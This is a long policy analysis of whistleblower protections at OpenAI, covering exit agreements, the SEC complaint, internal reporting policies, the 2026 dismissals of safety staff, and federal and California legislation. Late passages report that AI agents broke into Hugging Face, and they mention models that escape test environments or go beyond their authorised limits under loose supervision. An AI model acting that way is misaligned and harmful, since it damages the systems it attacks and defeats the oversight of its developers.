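Former employees have become more willing to criticise OpenAI under their own names. In April 2025 nine of them joined an open letter urging the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene in the restructuring (Goldman, 2025). In July 2026 Andrew Ho left the company and within a day wrote on X that the leading AI laboratories were overvalued. He said in *‘I’m just stuck’* (Roytburg, 2026) that he held about $700,000 of OpenAI shares, which he could not sell until the company went public and a further waiting period passed.

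Ho's case is an encouraging sign that former employees could speak freely, since he disparaged the value of his own shares while he was still unable to sell them. But he was discussing business rather than safety, and he advised former colleagues to sell in a tender offer "if you're eligible". Two years after the senators' question, eligibility still determined who could sell OpenAI equity for cash. Nothing in Ho's account suggests that the company was punishing him.

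Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He had worked at OpenAI and still held equity in it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He left Anthropic before any of his equity there vested, and pointed out that this gave him nothing to gain from raising its valuation. Equity can discourage former employees from criticising a company, and can also make the public doubt their praise.

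These few examples of former employees speaking out do not show how many others still feel constrained, because people who stay silent do not appear in the news.

The most recent dispute concerns jobs rather than equity. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety and alignment, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They publicly accused the company of using pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI denied the allegations and said all three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information.

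Without the evidence behind the dismissals, outsiders cannot tell who is right. The three could at least attack the company publicly within days of leaving, which the exit papers of early 2024 would have made very expensive. They also warned that their dismissal was frightening colleagues still at OpenAI. Those employees have salaries and unvested equity to lose, and the promises to former employees do little to protect them.

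## Whether employees could report risks inside the company and to the government

OpenAI's 2024 promises about equity protected former employees who criticised the company in public, but did less for employees who wanted to give regulators confidential evidence, which their nondisclosure agreements might still forbid. On 1 July 2024, three weeks before the five senators wrote to Altman, lawyers for one or more anonymous whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's agreements broke the law by discouraging reports to regulators.

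### The complaint to the SEC

The lawyers wrote to the SEC's chairman, Gary Gensler, about a formal complaint that the whistleblowers had recently filed. Warren and Trahan later put its four allegations to Altman:

1. The nondisparagement clauses made no exception for telling the SEC about violations of securities law. An employee who reported that OpenAI had deceived its investors could therefore seem to be breaking her contract.
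2. Employees needed the company's consent before they disclosed confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI would have learned who planned to report it, and could have refused.
3. Employees had to keep the agreements confidential, even though the agreements themselves violated securities law. Someone who suspected that a clause was illegal could not safely show it to a regulator.
4. Employees had to give up the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers. A person who was already risking her career would have had one less reason to come forward.

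The whistleblowers gave the SEC copies of the agreements, but the public has not seen all of them, and the lawyers who called them illegal were acting for a client and so are not neutral. The exit documents that Vox published in May do support part of the complaint, since they barred departing employees from even acknowledging that the agreement existed.

It was also unclear how many of the terms still applied. Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* (2024) noted that the lawyers sometimes called the agreements "prior NDAs". They wanted the SEC to act even if OpenAI had already changed its contracts, because they thought new wording would not undo the "code of silence" employees had absorbed. They asked the agency to fine the company, to obtain every OpenAI agreement containing an NDA, including those with investors, and to make the company tell past and current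 employees that they could report violations confidentially.

### Why an SEC rule could reach a private company

The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which appears in the eCFR as *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*. It begins "No person may take any action to impede an individual from communicating directly" with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation. The rule exempts only agreements about information from a lawyer's work for a client.

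The rule's words "no person" include privately held companies, which can also break securities law, for instance by misleading the investors who buy their equity. According to National Law Review, a federal court in New York rejected the argument that the SEC had exceeded its authority by applying the rule to any "person".

The words "any action" matter as much, because they make enforcing a confidentiality agreement, or threatening to, only one example of what the rule forbids. A company can also break the rule just by putting a restrictive clause in a contract. OpenAI's main defence on equity was that it had never used its power to cancel anyone's equity, and that defence would have been much weaker here.

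The closest precedent was a settlement the SEC (2023) announced in September 2023 with Monolith Resources, a private energy and technology company in Nebraska. From February 2020 to March 2023, Monolith had asked certain departing employees to sign agreements waiving any whistleblower award. According to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Sanctions Privately Held Company for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule*, 22 people signed, and this was the SEC's first such case against a privately held company. Monolith paid $225,000 without admitting or denying the findings.

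Monolith's contract was milder than the ones the OpenAI whistleblowers described. According to National Law Review, it expressly let former employees take part in government investigations and barred them only from collecting whistleblower awards. The SEC still found a violation, because the awards exist to encourage people to come forward. If OpenAI's agreements also made employees waive these awards, that clause alone could have supported a case, even without the more serious allegation about prior consent.

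Monolith's penalty was about $10,000 for each person who signed, and it would have been higher if the company had not already written to them to correct the agreement. OpenAI's corrections might therefore have reduced a fine but would not necessarily have prevented one. Larger firms have paid more. Legal Dive compared the OpenAI allegations with the case of D.E. Shaw, which the SEC fined $10 million in 2023 for forbidding employees to disclose confidential information to outsiders, with no exception for SEC whistleblowers.

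Even $10 million would have been a minor expense for OpenAI. Its employees would probably have benefited more from an official notice telling them which clauses they could ignore.

No SEC decision on the complaint appears to be public. An SEC spokesperson told Law360 that the agency does not comment on whether a whistleblower submission exists, so outsiders cannot tell whether the SEC declined to investigate, closed a case without announcing it or still has one open. Grassley asked OpenAI about SEC investigations of the company, and a public reply would have answered this.

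### The hotline and the published policy

OpenAI responded to the charge that it silenced staff by saying they already had several ways to report concerns. Kwon had cited the anonymous Integrity Line, which he dated to March 2024, and the handbook, which he said allowed reports to "any national, federal, state, or local government agency". On its website, OpenAI (2026) dates the hotline to April 2024. Both dates are before Vox's first story about the exit papers.

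Kwon's account and the whistleblowers' complaint do not contradict each other, since an employee's contract could have forbidden what her handbook allowed.

In October 2024, two months after the last of the three letters from Congress, OpenAI (2024) published a three-page Raising Concerns Policy. OpenAI was the first leading AI company to publish its internal whistleblowing policy, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises and campaigns for people inside AI companies.

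The 2024 policy covered officers, employees and outside workers. They could report concerns to their manager, human resources, the legal department or the Integrity Line, and OpenAI forbade staff to try to identify anyone who used the line anonymously. Under the policy, OpenAI would investigate AI safety concerns only when someone had broken a law, a regulation or a company policy. It would send objections to "business or policy choices", including research plans and product launches, to the teams responsible for them.

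Under those terms, if an engineer had complained that a week was too short to test GPT-4o, OpenAI would have referred her complaint to the people who had set the timetable, unless she could point to a rule they had broken. The five senators had asked to whom OpenAI's channels reported, and this arrangement was inadequate for many safety concerns.

The policy was also narrower than Kwon's description of the handbook in one respect. OpenAI promised not to stop reports to agencies that enforce laws or regulations, which left out the AI Safety Institute because it tested models but did not enforce any laws or regulations.

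OpenAI (2026) replaced the policy on 12 January 2026 with a 13-page version. It now has a separate category for "AI Safety Concerns", which it defines as any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could pose a risk of harm to customers, other people or society. An employee no longer needs to find a broken rule before she raises one. But OpenAI handles these concerns differently from misconduct:

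| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Deliberately breaking a safety policy | Weak protection against a known misuse |
| Who handles it | Usually Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security | Compliance, with subject experts |
| What they try to establish | Whether someone broke a law or policy | Whether the right people made the decision with enough information |
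| Board committee that may hear of it | Audit Committee | Safety and Security Committee |
| Deadlines | Acknowledgement within two business days and normally an update within 30 days | None stated |

OpenAI writes that its review of a safety concern is not "a formal investigation in nature". If the reviewers find that the right managers knew about a danger and chose to accept it, the matter can end there.

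This is defensible because researchers often disagree about how dangerous a model is, and a compliance officer is badly placed to overrule them. But the process is weakest when senior managers knowingly accept too much risk, which was roughly Leike's complaint when he resigned.

Employees may also find it hard to tell the two categories apart. OpenAI lists failure to follow its Preparedness Framework as a safety concern, but an intentional violation of its safety policies as misconduct. A researcher who notices that her team skipped a required test may not know whether anyone skipped it intentionally, yet whether OpenAI investigates her report could depend on that.

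The new policy is clearer about reporting to the government. Employees are "always free" to report to an outside authority and do not have to tell OpenAI first, whereas the SEC complaint alleged that they needed the company's consent. OpenAI lists authorities including the SEC, Congress and the California Attorney General's hotline, and mentions reports of potentially catastrophic safety issues. It does not list journalists or outside safety groups. According to an appendix for staff in the European Union, the law there may protect public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public.

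AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations about the old policy, and judged that the new one significantly or partly met eight of them. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already working on the revision when the recommendations arrived. By then, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published a policy.

### What a hotline's existence leaves unproved

Whether employees use OpenAI's hotline depends on what they think will happen to them afterwards. OpenAI's reply to the senators contained no evidence about that, so Warren and Trahan asked how much the hotline had been used and what had come of the reports.

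They needed the answers together because the number of reports alone would have been easy to misread. Forty reports in a year might mean that staff trusted the reporting line or that the company had forty serious problems, while zero might mean that all was well or that nobody dared to call. It would be sensible for only two of the forty to reach the board if the rest were about expense claims, but alarming if they were about rushed tests.

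OpenAI does not appear to have published any such figures. AIWI found nothing in the 2026 policy about measuring how well the system works or reporting on it regularly to the board, the staff or the public. The policy also gives employees no way to appeal an outcome. AIWI warned that well-informed employees might avoid the channel for these reasons, especially if their concern involved senior leaders. In its campaign for companies to publish their policies, AIWI claims to have evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their employer's whistleblowing policy. That claim is about the whole industry, and it comes from a group that wants the policies to change.

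Warren and Trahan also asked which document governs if the handbook and a signed agreement conflict, which affects what an employee can rely on in a dispute. An employer can usually change its handbook at any time, while a signed contract is more likely to bind both sides. AIWI notes that an internal policy creates no enforceable right unless the company explicitly says so and does not disclaim it elsewhere, and that American technology companies commonly reserve the power to dismiss staff at will.

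The conflict matters less for reports to the SEC about securities violations, because Rule 21F-17 forbids the company to enforce a clause that impedes them. The rule doesn't cover reports to other agencies about a dangerous model, so an employee who made one might have only the handbook to rely on against the terms of her contract.

OpenAI's 2026 policy does not settle whether it or the company's confidentiality agreements prevail when they conflict. On the accompanying web page, OpenAI says the agreements still prohibit current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, "subject to the right to make protected disclosures", citing the importance of its technology to national security. The agreements therefore do not prevent reports that the law protects. If the law does not protect a report, an employee is still "always free" to make it under the policy, but her contract may forbid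 her to include the evidence.

### Dangers that break no law

The Right to Warn letter had pointed out that many of the dangers it raised could arise without anyone breaking the law. In 2024, for example, no federal law required OpenAI to test whether a model could help someone design a pathogen, and none set a level of danger at which the company had to stop.

A researcher who found such a danger could try to file a securities complaint arguing that OpenAI had told investors its model was safe. That would work only if the company had misled them. If the company openly described the danger and released the model anyway, the complaint would fail, though the public would be no safer.

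Employees' legal protection also depended on whom they told. The Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, forbids retaliation against people who report securities violations to the SEC. But AIWI points out that the Supreme Court denied this protection in *Digital Realty* to employees who had reported only inside their company. An OpenAI employee who called the Integrity Line first, as the company preferred, could therefore have had less protection than one who went straight to the government.

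AIWI also cites research that more than 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involve people who reported internally. Reporting internally therefore does not guarantee protection from retaliation. The figure does not prove that internal reporting is riskier than going to the government, since most employees probably tell someone at work first.

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said in October 2026 that California law protects whistleblowers who report to the government or inside their company, but not those who go to the press or to private outsiders. He also said the law probably should not protect disclosures to outside safety groups (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*).

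| What an OpenAI employee reported | To whom | Her legal position in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The company misled its investors | The SEC | Protected by Rule 21F-17 and Dodd-Frank |
| The company misled its investors | Only the Integrity Line | Outside Dodd-Frank, with some protection from California law |
| A lawful release could endanger the public | A government agency | Unclear |
| Confidential details of that danger | A newspaper or outside safety group | Probably unprotected |

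It is unclear whether employees are protected when they report dangers that break no law, and this has mattered in practice since the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw that a model might escape its test environment and warned a government body. They thought it was still unclear, two years after the senators wrote, whether existing law would have protected her.

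Lawmakers had some reason to tie whistleblower protection to reports of illegal acts. An agency can check whether a company broke a rule, but competent researchers may disagree in good faith about whether a model is dangerous. If the law protected every disagreement, employers might struggle to keep secrets or dismiss anyone who had once objected to a launch.

That argument is strong against a right to publish confidential material but much weaker against confidential reports to government. If a researcher mistakenly reports a danger to an agency, officials waste some time but the company keeps its secrets. Even so, The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets.

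### The dismissals of 2026

In January 2026, the month it published its new policy, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotica for verified adults, and had raised concerns about child safety. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissal, and other articles summarised its story, including Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*.

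OpenAI fired her after a leave of absence, alleging sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". The company said that she had made valuable contributions and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised, according to Thubron (2026), in *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim*.

Sources told the Journal that OpenAI's advisory council on wellbeing and AI shared her doubts about the product and had asked the company to reconsider the release. That makes her objection look reasonable, but it is not evidence about why she lost her job. Sayidali and colleagues stress that OpenAI dismissed her within weeks of her objections, but the timing is not evidence either. A company has to act on a well-founded discrimination complaint, whatever the accused person thinks of its products.

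Outsiders cannot judge the case without knowing when the colleague complained, who investigated, what they found and how OpenAI had treated similar complaints, and none of this is public. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case, and that other employees will draw their own lesson from it. One of them, Karl Koch, also leads AIWI, so the criticisms in their article and in AIWI's assessment are not independent of each other.

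It is also unclear whether Beiermeister used the Integrity Line or objected only in ordinary meetings. The choice might have made little difference under the 2024 policy, because the company referred concerns about product launches to the teams in charge of the launches.

OpenAI's dismissal of Balesni, Korbak and Wang at the start of October 2026 raised a different problem. The company's policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct, but safety researchers increasingly work with outside organisations as part of their jobs. Korbak says he was OpenAI's technical contact when it gave the outside safety organisations METR and Redwood Research six days to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

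In an open letter, the three researchers wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They said they had coordinated their conversations with outsiders with board members and senior executives, and that Wang had told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive email. If executives did approve the conversations, it is hard to see how talking to outsiders could in itself justify dismissal.

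OpenAI replied that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private, as Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reported. Privacy is a fair reason for an employer to say little, but the three former employees had already made the dispute public and had invited OpenAI to write to them with any specific concerns.

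After losing their jobs, the three wrote openly to OpenAI's board members, its Safety and Security Committee and its Safety Advisory Group, among others. Under OpenAI's policy, Compliance may send a serious safety concern to the committee or the advisory group. By the end of October, twenty House Democrats had written to Altman asking him to protect whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

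## What the letters changed

In October 2026, twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman asking for protections that senators had already raised with him in 2024. The 2024 letters had not settled the matter, but on a generous view they won commitments from OpenAI. A sceptic would answer that Kwon only repeated to senators what journalists had forced out of the company in May 2024. It is also possible that OpenAI's replies hardly mattered and the letters were useful mainly as preparation for a law.

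### Before and after 22 July 2024

The timing of OpenAI's concessions helps show whether the letters or press coverage prompted them. If the letters did, OpenAI should have made its main changes after the five senators wrote on 22 July.

| Date | What changed | Most obvious pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|
| March or April 2024 | OpenAI opens the Integrity Line | None that is public |
| 23 May 2024 | It promises not to cancel vested equity and releases most former staff from nondisparagement terms | Vox's reports |
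| Late May 2024 | It sets up the Safety and Security Committee | The resignations of Sutskever and Leike |
| Mid-June 2024 | It gives former staff equal limits in tender offers | CNBC's report of 11 June |
| July 2024, day unclear | It sends staff a second message and revises its documents | The SEC complaint, press reports and calls from Grassley's staff |
| **22 July 2024** | **The five senators write** | |
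| 31 July 2024 | Kwon repeats the equity promise and restates the computing pledge | The senators' letter |
| 29 August 2024 | OpenAI agrees to let the AI Safety Institute test its models | Talks that had begun by 31 July |
| October 2024 | It publishes its Raising Concerns Policy | The three letters, the SEC complaint and the Right to Warn letter |
| October 2025 | The Safety and Security Committee gains the power to halt a release | The attorneys general of California and Delaware |
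| January 2026 | OpenAI publishes a longer policy on raising concerns | A new California law and AIWI's campaign |

The sceptics are right about exit agreements, because OpenAI gave up its power over vested equity six days after Vox's first story and two months before any of the letters. Sayidali and colleagues also credit media coverage, and say that the law offered Kokotajlo little protection.

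The senators' letter made OpenAI's equity promise harder to withdraw. OpenAI had already made the promise in a memo to former employees, and Kwon repeated it to five senators. A later manager who broke it would have had to explain the change to them as well as to former staff. The gain was modest, since Kwon added little to the promise and did not answer the question about tender offers.

The testing agreement came after the letters, but that does not show that they caused it. None of the three letters was addressed to Anthropic, yet it signed a similar agreement on the same day. The institute was evidently seeking access from several companies. Question 9 may have made it more awkward for OpenAI to abandon the talks, but nobody has published evidence that it did.

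The best evidence that the letters had an effect is probably the whistleblowing policy OpenAI published in October 2024. Warren and Trahan had asked for the employee handbook in August, and OpenAI published the policy before rivals that had not received these letters. But OpenAI was also the company with the scandal over exit papers and the complaint to the SEC, so it had other reasons to publish first.

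The strongest new terms came later, from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have obstructed the restructuring OpenAI needed. They obtained a committee with the power to stop a release. The senators had asked about the same committee fifteen months earlier, but OpenAI only described it to them.

### From Grassley's letter to a bill

OpenAI's former staff reached Congress through testimony as well as through the letters. On 17 September 2024, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from four people who had worked at AI companies or sat on their boards. William Saunders, one of the Right to Warn signatories, testified that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers at OpenAI could have stolen its most advanced models. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, also testified. Saunders and others asked for better whistleblower protection.

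Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025. By then Republicans controlled the Senate, and he chaired the Judiciary Committee. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) lists five cosponsors: the Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz, and the Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley. Of the five, only Schatz had signed the 22 July letter. The other four sat with Grassley on the Judiciary Committee, and Hawley had been the senior Republican on the subcommittee that heard Saunders testify.

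Direct evidence links the AI Whistleblower Protection Act to Grassley's own letter. When 22 organisations endorsed the bill in 2025, his office issued a release that cited his 2024 letter to Altman as background. His office's release introducing the bill, *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, repeats the letter's argument that severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage AI workers from going to the federal government. The bill addresses that problem far more than limits on public criticism, which had worried the five senators.

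The bill might have been introduced even without the letter. Grassley had worked on whistleblower law for decades, and in June 2025 he said that AI whistleblowers had come to him directly, according to his office. Some of the same people were also behind the bill and the earlier complaints. Stephen Kohn, the lawyer who spoke for OpenAI whistleblowers in 2024, chairs the board of the National Whistleblower Center, which campaigned for the bill. The whistleblowers may therefore have prompted both the letter and the bill.

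OpenAI's answers seem to have contributed little. A year after Grassley asked for the company's agreements, his office was still calling their use "alleged". The word may only reflect legal caution, but if the documents had given Grassley clear proof, he would have had good reason to mention it. If the letter helped the bill, it did so by putting the problem on record and leaving Grassley with questions that OpenAI had not publicly answered.

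### What the bill would protect

In the text Grassley's office released, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It defines "employer" as nearly anyone in commerce who pays such a person for work, so hospitals and banks that use AI would have to comply, not just OpenAI.

The bill protects reports on two subjects. One is an "AI security vulnerability," a security lapse that could let someone acquire "emerging" AI technology, by theft or other means. Technology counts as emerging if it is about as capable as the best systems of its time. Aschenbrenner's memo about espionage would probably have qualified, although he sent it to the board. Inside a company, the bill protects reports to a supervisor or to someone "working for the employer" who can act on them, and lawyers could argue over whether that includes an outside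 director.

Under the bill, an "AI violation" can be a breach of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The bill would close much of the gap described by the Right to Warn signatories, because an employee could report a danger that involved no breach of law.

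A whistleblower would need only a reasonable belief that what she reports fits one of the bill's definitions, even if she turns out to be wrong. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* compares this to other whistleblower laws, which also do not require proof that someone broke the law.

Under the bill, a whistleblower could report outside the company to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, a congressional committee or any member of Congress, but not to journalists or private safety organisations. Balesni, Korbak and Wang therefore could not have relied on the bill to protect their conversations with outside researchers, whatever the truth about their dismissals.

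An employer could not dismiss, demote, threaten, blacklist or otherwise discriminate against someone for making a protected report. The ban also covers "post-employment" terms, so it could apply if a company excluded a former employee from a tender offer because she had written to a senator. It would not protect a former employee excluded for criticising the company on X.

A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not decided within 180 days, and she had not caused the delay in bad faith, she could sue in federal court and have a jury trial. The bill borrows its burden of proof from a law protecting airline workers, under which the worker must show that her report contributed to the employer's action. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. This standard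 would help workers in cases like those of 2026, where OpenAI denied retaliation but gave the public few details.

If she won, the employer would have to reinstate her with the seniority she would have had, pay twice her lost wages with interest, and cover her other losses and legal costs. These remedies might not cover an OpenAI researcher's forfeited equity. Suppose she earned $300,000 a year, lost her job for a year, and forfeited $1 million in unvested equity. She would receive at least $600,000 in back pay if the court counted only salary. The bill does not mention equity, so she would have to persuade the court that it belonged in back pay, in her other losses or under the general power to order "any other appropriate remedy".

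Unless Congress adds a longer deadline, many workers could also lose their claim within three months, because they must complain to the Department of Labor before they can sue, and the airline law gives them 90 days to do that. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) points to a six-year period for bringing a claim, but that period applies to the later lawsuit, and the bill also sets a shorter limit of three years from when the worker learned the facts or should have.

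### Contracts under the bill

The bill's clause on contracts relates most closely to the events of 2024. A worker's rights under the bill "may not be waived or altered by any contract", policy or condition of employment. An employer also could not require private arbitration before a worker seeks relief. For reports that the bill protects, it would no longer matter whether OpenAI's handbook or its contracts prevail, which Warren and Trahan had asked.

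Grassley said in June 2025 that the bill was not about "ending companies' rights to confidentiality". OpenAI could still use a nondisclosure agreement to stop an engineer from giving a model's design to a competitor or a newspaper, but not to take away her protection when she reported a dangerous security lapse to Congress. The bill protects only "lawful" acts, however, and does not specify whether copying confidential files as evidence would be lawful.

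Grassley's bill also leaves nondisparagement agreements mostly untouched. Kokotajlo believed he was giving up about $2 million to be able to criticise OpenAI in public. Under the bill, a company could still offer a departing employee the same deal, as long as the agreement did not interfere with protected reports. The issues in the five senators' second and third questions would still depend on company promises and state contract law.

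The bill also does not pay whistleblowers, and The Legal 500 contrasts it with the SEC's award programme. A worker at OpenAI could recover her losses from retaliation but would have no financial reason to report.

### A report that the tests took only a week

The complaint about GPT-4o is a useful test of the bill. If an engineer at OpenAI told Senator Schatz's office that managers had cut the safety tests of a new model to one week, she would meet the first two conditions, because she is an employee and a report to any member of Congress counts. It is harder to say whether a short test is an "AI violation".

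No federal law in 2024 set a minimum testing time. She would therefore need to reasonably believe that the company was failing to respond to a substantial and specific danger. Her position depends on what she knows:

| What she reports | Would the bill protect her? |
|---|---|
| The tests showed that the model could help someone make a pathogen, and managers released it unchanged | Very probably |
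| Managers skipped the test for help with pathogens, although an earlier version had given worrying answers | Probably |
| The team ran every test, found nothing serious and had no time to repeat any | Doubtful |
| The week was stressful and she thinks a month would be safer | Probably not |

The doubtful case roughly matches what the public knows about GPT-4o. A rushed test may miss a danger, and the engineer cannot easily be specific about one that nobody has found. She could argue that releasing a powerful model without knowing what it can do is itself a specific danger. A court might agree, but she would be risking her career by relying on that argument.

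Sayidali and colleagues are more optimistic about the standard. They note that federal law has applied the "substantial and specific" test to government workers for decades, and that courts have not required a looming catastrophe. Those decisions would help the engineer show that the danger was large enough, but would help her less if she could describe the danger only as unknown.

Even so, the bill would improve her position. She might now have to frame her report as securities fraud or rely on a handbook that her contract may override. Under the bill, she could at least describe the actual problem to a senator and would have a fair chance of getting her job back if OpenAI fired her for it.

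### California's narrower law

California passed its own law first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law applies to developers of the most computationally demanding models. It protects workers who report a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", or a violation of SB 53 by the company, to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company.

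Sayidali and colleagues prefer the federal bill because "catastrophic" has a demanding definition, which they put at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. They do not discuss the second route, which could be easier for an engineer to use. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If OpenAI committed to a test in its framework and a manager skipped it, the engineer could report that without showing that anyone was likely to die.

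The law also forbids companies to make or enforce contracts that prevent these reports. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must give workers an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and inform directors every quarter. The law probably influenced the policy OpenAI published in January 2026 more than the 2024 letters did. That policy states no deadline for AI safety concerns, although California now requires monthly updates on the most serious ones.

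Critics objected to late amendments that narrowed the bill's protections. Earlier versions had covered employees generally, as well as some contractors and unpaid advisers. The final law protects only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A security engineer who notices that a model could be stolen, or a product manager who hears that an executive overruled the safety team, would not clearly qualify. The amendments made it easier for companies to predict who might be a protected whistleblower, but they excluded people who might learn of a danger by accident.

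| | Grassley's bill | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Current and former employees and contractors | Employees responsible for critical safety risks |
| Danger needed, if no law is broken | Substantial and specific | Substantial and specific, and arising from a catastrophic risk |
| Report to a member of Congress | Protected | Unclear; the law says "a federal authority" |
| Anonymous channel inside the company | Not required | Required for large developers |
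| Status in December 2026 | Pending | In force |

Other workers in California can still use the state's general whistleblower law if they report illegal conduct. The engineer who thought one week of tests was too short might have no protection under either state law, unless the company had broken its published framework.

### Why the bill has not passed

Grassley's bill concerns employment, so the Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP) rather than to Grassley's own committee. The 22 organisations that endorsed the bill in 2025 wrote to the HELP chairman, Bill Cassidy, whose support mattered more than Grassley's for getting it to a vote.

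MeriTalk reported that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu had agreed to lead a matching bill in the House. LegiPlex, a bill tracker, lists it as H.R. 3460 in *Us Congress Senate Bill SB1792*. Unlike most AI bills, the proposal had sponsors from both parties in both chambers.

In June 2026, Grassley and Coons filed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the defence bill, which Congress passes every year and which can carry unrelated measures into law. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They also said the amendment added contractors, though the original text already covered independent contractors. A separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, had its own whistleblower terms.

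In late September 2026 Grassley asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent. This procedure avoids a committee vote and a long debate, but any one senator can block the bill, as CBS News explains in *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*, a story about electricity costs. The attempt failed, and on 5 November The Legal 500 still described the bill as pending. It did not name an objector or explain the failure.

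Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Rand Paul stopped a bill by fellow Republican John Kennedy that would have required an emergency shutdown switch in advanced AI systems. Paul thought Congress should understand the technology first, and asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into software that checks prescriptions (News (2026), in *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*). Mark Warner, one of the five senators who wrote to OpenAI in July 2024, promised to keep pushing his AI safety bill after a Republican objection stopped it (Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

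Paul's point about breadth could also apply to Grassley's bill, since its definitions of AI and employer would reach well beyond the large laboratories. But the objection is weaker there, because a hospital would not have to redesign any software to comply. It would only have to refrain from punishing a nurse or programmer who reported a serious danger.

The House would also have had to pass the proposal, and it had already gone home until after the November elections, as McDaniel (2026) reported on 18 September in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*. When members returned, negotiators were still deciding what to put in the year-end defence bill, and most of the public argument was about exports of AI chips to China. More than two years after Grassley's letter, the federal protection he wanted was still only a proposal. If it does not pass, either in the defence bill or on its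 own, before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The letter after the Hugging Face attack

By the summer of 2026, members of Congress had a more urgent reason to write to Altman. On 10 August, 29 House Democrats led by Greg Casar and Doris Matsui sent him 23 questions about the agents that had broken into Hugging Face and gave him two weeks to answer (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026).

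The members asked for records much more often than the five senators had. They wanted OpenAI to publish the logs of the attack. They also requested the instructions and scoring incentives it had given the models, and the models' "reasoning traces", the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. If OpenAI preferred not to hand over the traces, it could describe them in detail instead. The members also asked for times, model versions and counts, such as how often in the past year an internal model had gone beyond its authorised limits.

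Such requests are harder to satisfy with a general statement about safety. Outsiders could also check some of the answers, because Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and had its own information about when it happened. In 2024, by contrast, only OpenAI knew how much compute the Superalignment team had used. The House members also asked for some assurances, including a commitment to guardrails that would "guarantee" no repeat. OpenAI could hardly give that guarantee honestly, since any complex system can fail again.

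The members compared OpenAI's conduct with its public commitments, especially its Preparedness Framework. In question 22, they wrote that OpenAI had rated a model as high risk for cybersecurity but released it without some of the safeguards the framework prescribed. The company had justified this by saying the model could not act independently for long. After the attack, the members asked what OpenAI was doing to comply.

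The House members did not mention the 2024 letters or Kwon's reply. In Question 6, they asked whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of such an incident. In 2024 Kwon had named the channels an employee could use to give that warning. The House members could have tested his general assurance against this incident by asking whether anyone had used the Integrity Line, who had read the report, and whether it had reached the Safety and Security Committee.

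According to a New York Times article of 29 September, cited by Lau and colleagues, staff had warned that OpenAI supervised its model tests too loosely, and executives had dismissed the warnings to avoid delaying releases. If that is accurate, protection against retaliation would not have been enough by itself, because at least some employees did speak up and managers did not act. The employees might also have needed a regulator or congressional committee that could demand the records and stop the tests.

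Casar and his colleagues could not demand the records either, because they were in the minority party. In the letter, they called for hearings and a full investigation, but they had no power to open them.

### What the new majorities can demand

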